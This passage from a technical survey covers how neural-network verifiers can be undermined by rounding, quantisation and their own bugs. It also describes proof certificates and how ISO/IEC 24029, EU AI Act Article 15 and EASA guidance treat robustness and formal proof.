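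Such errors are usually tiny, but a malicious designer could build a sum like this into a network. A verifier that computes 0 might then prove a property that fails on a machine that computes 1. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) notes that earlier researchers exploited floating-point errors to defeat verification guarantees. It describes the existing remedies, such as much wider bounds or exact arithmetic, as too inefficient to be practical on small devices.

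The deployed network may also differ from the verified one on purpose, because small devices often store weights with fewer digits to save memory and time (quantisation). Suppose a classifier adds up 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight, and a device rounds every weight to the nearest 1/256. Rounding can change each weight by up to 1/512 and the score by up to 1,000/512, or about 2. A proof that the original classifier's score stays at least 0.1 above the decision boundary would not cover the quantised classifier.

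A network can also change when engineers convert it from one software format to another. *TorchLean* (2026) warns that a verifier may prove a property of one version while the deployed system runs a different one. It proposes defining the network once in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and giving execution and verification the same mathematical meaning.

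### Arithmetic that a proof can rely on

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value always lies between them. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) uses this outward rounding to check certificates that a system's possible paths converge. Its verifier may reject a candidate certificate using ordinary arithmetic, but it can accept one only using outward-rounded bounds. The guarantee still depends on the processor and a software library rounding as specified, which the accompanying checks can test but not prove.

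Not all the competition tools round outward. PyRAT's developers promise sound rounding on ordinary processors, but the tool can also use graphics processors for speed, and in 2026 it ran on a machine that had one.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) lists what remains unproved even after outward rounding. Its certificates rely on the program that computes them and on the computer's basic operations, both tested but not proved correct. They also assume that functions such as the exponential have an error of at most two units in the last digit, a bound the researchers measured but did not prove. The proofs apply to the network in exact arithmetic, and the comparison with the actual program covers only sampled inputs.

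Some small networks can avoid rounding. Single precision represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly. If all the inputs and weights are whole numbers and no sum can exceed this limit in any order of addition, the computer never rounds. *Spec2Weights* (2026) proves a more general condition that also allows binary fractions. When the condition holds for every layer, running the network on all its permitted inputs proves how it behaves on them, whatever the order of addition. The method needs a finite set of inputs, and outside that set the network can give wrong answers without warning.

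### Finding bugs in verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs and can contain bugs. When no tool finds a counterexample, the organisers usually can't tell a correct proof from a false one. For example, on the ViT benchmark, which uses a type of image network called a vision transformer, ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most properties for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's ViT results could be a real advance, but it gave 10 incorrect results on other benchmarks, which is a reason to check the ViT results independently.

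One remedy is a benchmark with known answers. SAT ReLU consists of 100 random logic formulas converted into networks in much the same way as the clause above. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the organisers know which ones. Four tools solved all 100 problems. CORA gave one incorrect answer and SuperSimple gave 14.

SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from ordinary attacks. α,β-CROWN found the most, 45, while Vibecheck found 39, PyRAT found 7 and CORA found none. NeuralSAT gave 8 incorrect answers. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result in the regular track was also on this benchmark, which the tool's own team had proposed.

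A verifier can also check its own bounds. ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the outputs with the bounds it has computed. An output outside the bounds reveals a bug in the verifier, but the test can miss errors because an input that was not sampled may produce an output outside the bounds.

A stronger approach is to prove that the verifier is correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for the part of the verifier VERAPAK that divides the input space into smaller regions. Without such a proof, the program might keep dividing a region on a decision boundary forever, because the answer there could always be "unknown". The researchers modelled this part in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. The model uses exact real numbers, but the program is written in Python and rounds its numbers, so the researchers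 have to address this difference separately.

### Proofs that another program can check

If a verifier writes down its proof, users no longer have to trust the verifier. They need to trust only the program that checks the proof. For the two-neuron network, such a proof could consist of three entries:

| Case | Inequality | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| a < 0 | y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | Half of x₁ ≤ 1 plus half of −x₂ ≤ 1 |
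| a ≥ 0, b < 0 | y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | x₁ ≤ 1 plus x₂ ≤ 1 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | y = 2x₁ ≤ 2 | Twice x₁ ≤ 1 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each formula follows from the network and that the listed inequalities add up to the bound. It can use exact fractions, and it doesn't have to choose which neuron to split or search for the right multipliers, the tasks that take most of the verifier's effort.

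Programs that solve logic problems such as 3-SAT already produce proofs of this kind. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives an example with the clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". The proof has two steps. If x were false, the first clause would make y true and the second would fail, so x must be true. The third clause then makes y true and the fourth fails, so the clauses have no solution. Each step lists the earlier clauses it uses, so the checker never has to search. This keeps the checker small enough for researchers to prove it correct.

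In 2026, the competition required tools to supply evidence when they reported a violation, but not when they claimed to have proved a property. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal, and the NeuralSAT team has published a method for generating and checking them. Proofs can become very large, because a hard problem may need millions of cases and the proof file has to justify each one.

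## What standards and regulators ask for

A manufacturer who has proved a property of a network still needs a regulator or a customer to accept the proof as evidence of safety. The most relevant official texts are an ISO standard on formal methods for neural networks, the European Union's AI Act and guidance from the EU's aviation regulator. None of them requires a formal proof. They divide the three properties differently. The ISO standard sorts requirements by what the output must do, while the AI Act separates errors and faults from deliberate attacks.

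### Four properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary technical standards, many jointly with the electrical standards body IEC. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023), the second part of a series, explains how to select and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties. It distinguishes three results: a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

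ISO defines four properties. The last column of the table gives an example of each for a braking car.

| Property | Definition | Recommended for | Braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when the inputs change | Decisions, such as classification and identification | The command is "brake" at every distance below 27 m |
| Sensitivity | How far the output varies when the inputs change | Regression and interpolation, where the output is a number | A distance error of 0.5 m changes the braking rate by at most 0.3 m/s² |
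| Relevance | The order of the inputs by their effect on the output | Tasks that a person could also do | Distance affects the command more than the colour of the sky |
| Reachability | Whether an agent can reach a set of states in a given environment | Systems that act repeatedly on their surroundings | The car never reaches the obstacle |

ISO's example of reachability is an aircraft collision-avoidance network. The criterion can require that the aircraft never reach a collision state, given a model of the environment. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that their simplified systems meet this kind of requirement, and Bak and Tran showed that the original ACAS Xu networks do not. A reachability criterion can also require the system to reach goal states, such as a docking port. If the environment is random, the criterion gives the probability of reaching the states.

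The standard counts all four as robustness properties, so "robust" can mean that a label stays the same when the input changes slightly or that two aircraft never collide. A controller that never brakes is stable by ISO's definition but fails the reachability requirement. A supplier who claims robustness under this standard therefore needs to name the property and the set of inputs.

The ten ACAS Xu properties of a single decision come closest to what ISO calls global robustness, a guarantee that holds for all possible inputs, though ISO has no separate category for them. ISO mentions air traffic collision avoidance as a case where engineers can state such guarantees, because each input has a meaning. In ISO's example of local robustness, a picture of a car must keep its label when rotated by up to 5 degrees.

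### Noise and attack under one heading

ISO describes robustness specifications as covering conditions that can change "naturally or adversarially", and does not define a separate property for attacks. Its examples include a patient who lies slightly differently in a scanner and a self-driving car in changing weather.

The standard says that anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well with noisy inputs "shall" express a stability property. ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. This rule does not require manufacturers to attempt such a proof.

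A stability criterion has to hold throughout a stated domain, regardless of how likely each input is. This is stricter than many engineers need for noise. The classifier with 10,000 inputs fails the criterion, although independent random errors almost never change its label. An engineer who follows the criterion is in effect proving resistance to an attacker who can change every input by the same amount.

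The criterion is also stricter than plain local robustness because it uses information about the expected output, from the developer or a simulation, and so can expose a network that is consistently wrong. ISO advises against stability properties for chaotic systems, in which a tiny change in the input should sometimes change the output a lot.

ISO uses "sensitivity" for output variation in general, so a high sensitivity means that the output varies a lot. Grese and Pasareanu measure the smallest change in one input that alters the prediction, so a high number means the opposite. ISO's explanatory note describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which contradicts ISO's definition and is probably a slip for "more likely".

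Relevance has no counterpart among the three properties. A developer might require a network to recognise vehicles mainly by their wheels. ISO acknowledges that two networks can rank their inputs very differently and both be acceptable, and it suggests that experts vote to settle disagreements. A formal method can establish how a network ranks its inputs, but not whether that ranking is sensible.

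### The draft on statistical methods

Part 3 of the series covers statistical methods and is not yet a standard. ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) is a December 2025 draft, which ISO lists as under development with voting closed.

The draft divides robustness into in-domain robustness, which concerns unusual conditions within the system's intended use, and out-of-distribution robustness, which concerns conditions outside it. For a program that recognises the German spoken in Germany, background noise is in-domain and Austrian German is out-of-distribution. ISO classes resistance to adversarial examples as in-domain robustness, together with resistance to ordinary noise.

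However, the draft measures noise and attacks differently. For noise, engineers can compare the network's performance with and without the disturbance, or estimate the probability that the output changes. For attacks, they apply a method such as projected gradient descent, with a fixed maximum change to the input, and count the misclassified inputs, though a stronger attack might produce more.

Tests under Parts 2 and 3 can therefore give opposite results for the same network. The 10,000-input classifier fails a stability proof under Part 2 but easily passes a Part 3 test that compares the probability of a violation with a limit chosen in advance. It would also fail Part 3's attack measurement. Each result is correct for the property it concerns, but a buyer who sees only one could be badly misled.

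The draft's rule for testing robustness to a particular disturbance is too weak for safety-critical use because it sets no minimum number of tests. Engineers must set a limit on the failure rate beforehand, and the system counts as robust if the measured rate is lower. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and the engineers run 100 tests. A network then passes only if it has no failures, so one with a true failure rate of 2 percent has about a 13 percent chance (0.98^100) of passing.

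For reachability, ISO warns that statistical methods can miss action sequences that lead to forbidden states. Bak and Tran's random simulations, for example, missed a collision with a slow intruder. ISO recommends statistical methods only when the network's output space is small enough.

When developers deploy a network on hardware whose arithmetic differs from that used in testing, the ISO draft also recommends checking that the change does not break the limits established earlier. The check has to cover changes in the order of calculations as well as in numerical precision.

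### Article 15 of the AI Act

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies that may occur within the system or the environment". Paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use ...".

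The law thus separates accidental faults from attacks, which ISO combines. A distance sensor that freezes because of a loose cable falls under paragraph 4, and one that an attacker freezes falls under paragraph 5, although the car receives the same false reading. A single proof can be evidence for both paragraphs if it covers every error of a given size or every failure of a single sensor, as is possible for the median-based braking system of Vin and colleagues. Paragraph 4 lists technical redundancy as one way to achieve robustness. A bound on the probability of random errors, however, is evidence only for paragraph 4.

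Paragraph 5 lists the attacks that providers must address where appropriate:

- tampering with the training data
- tampering with pre-trained components
- inputs designed to cause a mistake
- attacks on confidentiality and the exploitation of flaws in the model

These correspond to different parts of a threat model, and a proof of local robustness addresses only the third. It does not protect against data theft, for example.

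Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but gives no numbers, such as a perturbation radius or a failure probability, and names no norm. It leaves others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods, with the Commission's encouragement. It also names no outcome that a system must avoid, such as a collision, so a provider has to take the safety specification from elsewhere, usually from the law on the product concerned.

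### When and to what Article 15 applies

As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply to any system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but left the article's wording unchanged. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

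Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to most of the machines discussed so far. The Act exempts AI in cars and aircraft from nearly all its requirements, but legislators must take those requirements into account when they write the rules for each sector. The European Union moved machinery, which includes factory robots, into the same group in 2026. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028. A car's braking network therefore has to satisfy vehicle law, which may or may not keep the division between faults and attacks.

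Under the 2026 amendment, if a high-risk system falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in that law, it counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The provider still has to show separately that the system is robust to errors and faults.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. A provider who follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The rest are still in development. A proof that follows ISO/IEC 24029-2 may persuade an assessor, but it does not give the provider the legal presumption.

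### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed its approach through guidance first and binding rules later. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, describes the main steps:

| Date | Document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI Roadmap 2.0 | Overall plan, with levels of AI from 0 (information only) to 3 (advanced automation) |
| March 2024 | Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance for AI that assists people or works with them under human oversight |
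| November 2025 | Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the AI Act |
| June 2026 | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance that adds advanced automation |

EASA's most recent draft matters for unmanned aircraft because the highest level includes operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA also extended the draft to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and to systems based on symbolic rules. The comment period closed on 12 August 2026.

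The specifications proposed in November 2025 are general. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add them to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's list of recent work for the September conference does not include that second proposal.

EASA's framework divides the subject differently. For AI assurance, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions, and robustness testing is one part of this evidence. EASA lists cyber threats, along with declining performance and changes in the data, among the things operators should detect and manage after deployment. The framework therefore starts from the intended function, which is closer to a domain specification than to a general robustness property.

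EASA sets objectives and largely leaves the choice of method to the developer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover which tools and methods to use. One of EASA's concepts is the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which the learned component has to work. This description would supply the input set X for a formal proof. It also guides the selection of training data, so a gap in it could affect both the network and the proof.

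### ForMuLA and the role of formal proof

EASA examined formal methods in ForMuLA, a joint project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace that reported in 2023. The use case was a network that estimates how much longer a bearing will last, a task similar to the one in the Collins Aerospace benchmark in the verification competition. The project concluded that formal methods can help to assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour.

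The first two properties are general, but defining compliance with intended behaviour requires knowledge of the machine. For a bearing, an engineer might require that more damage never lengthens the estimated life. A network could satisfy every stability limit and still violate this requirement, because those limits restrict the size of a change in the estimate but not its direction.

ForMuLA links these checks to certification objectives in EASA's guidance but does not recommend particular methods or tools. It supports using formal proof as one kind of evidence and does not require it for approval. The table compares the role of proof in each text.

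| Text | Status in December 2026 | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published, voluntary | The main subject, with rules for those who choose to use it |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft | A complement to statistical methods |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Adopted, not yet applicable | Not mentioned |
| EASA's guidance and ForMuLA | Guidance and research | One possible kind of evidence |

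A regulator who accepts a proof as evidence also has to decide how far to trust the program that produced it. EASA's principle for AI-based tools could help. A tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, but if people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs approval to a level that matches the risk. The same reasoning would favour network verifiers whose proofs a separate program can check.
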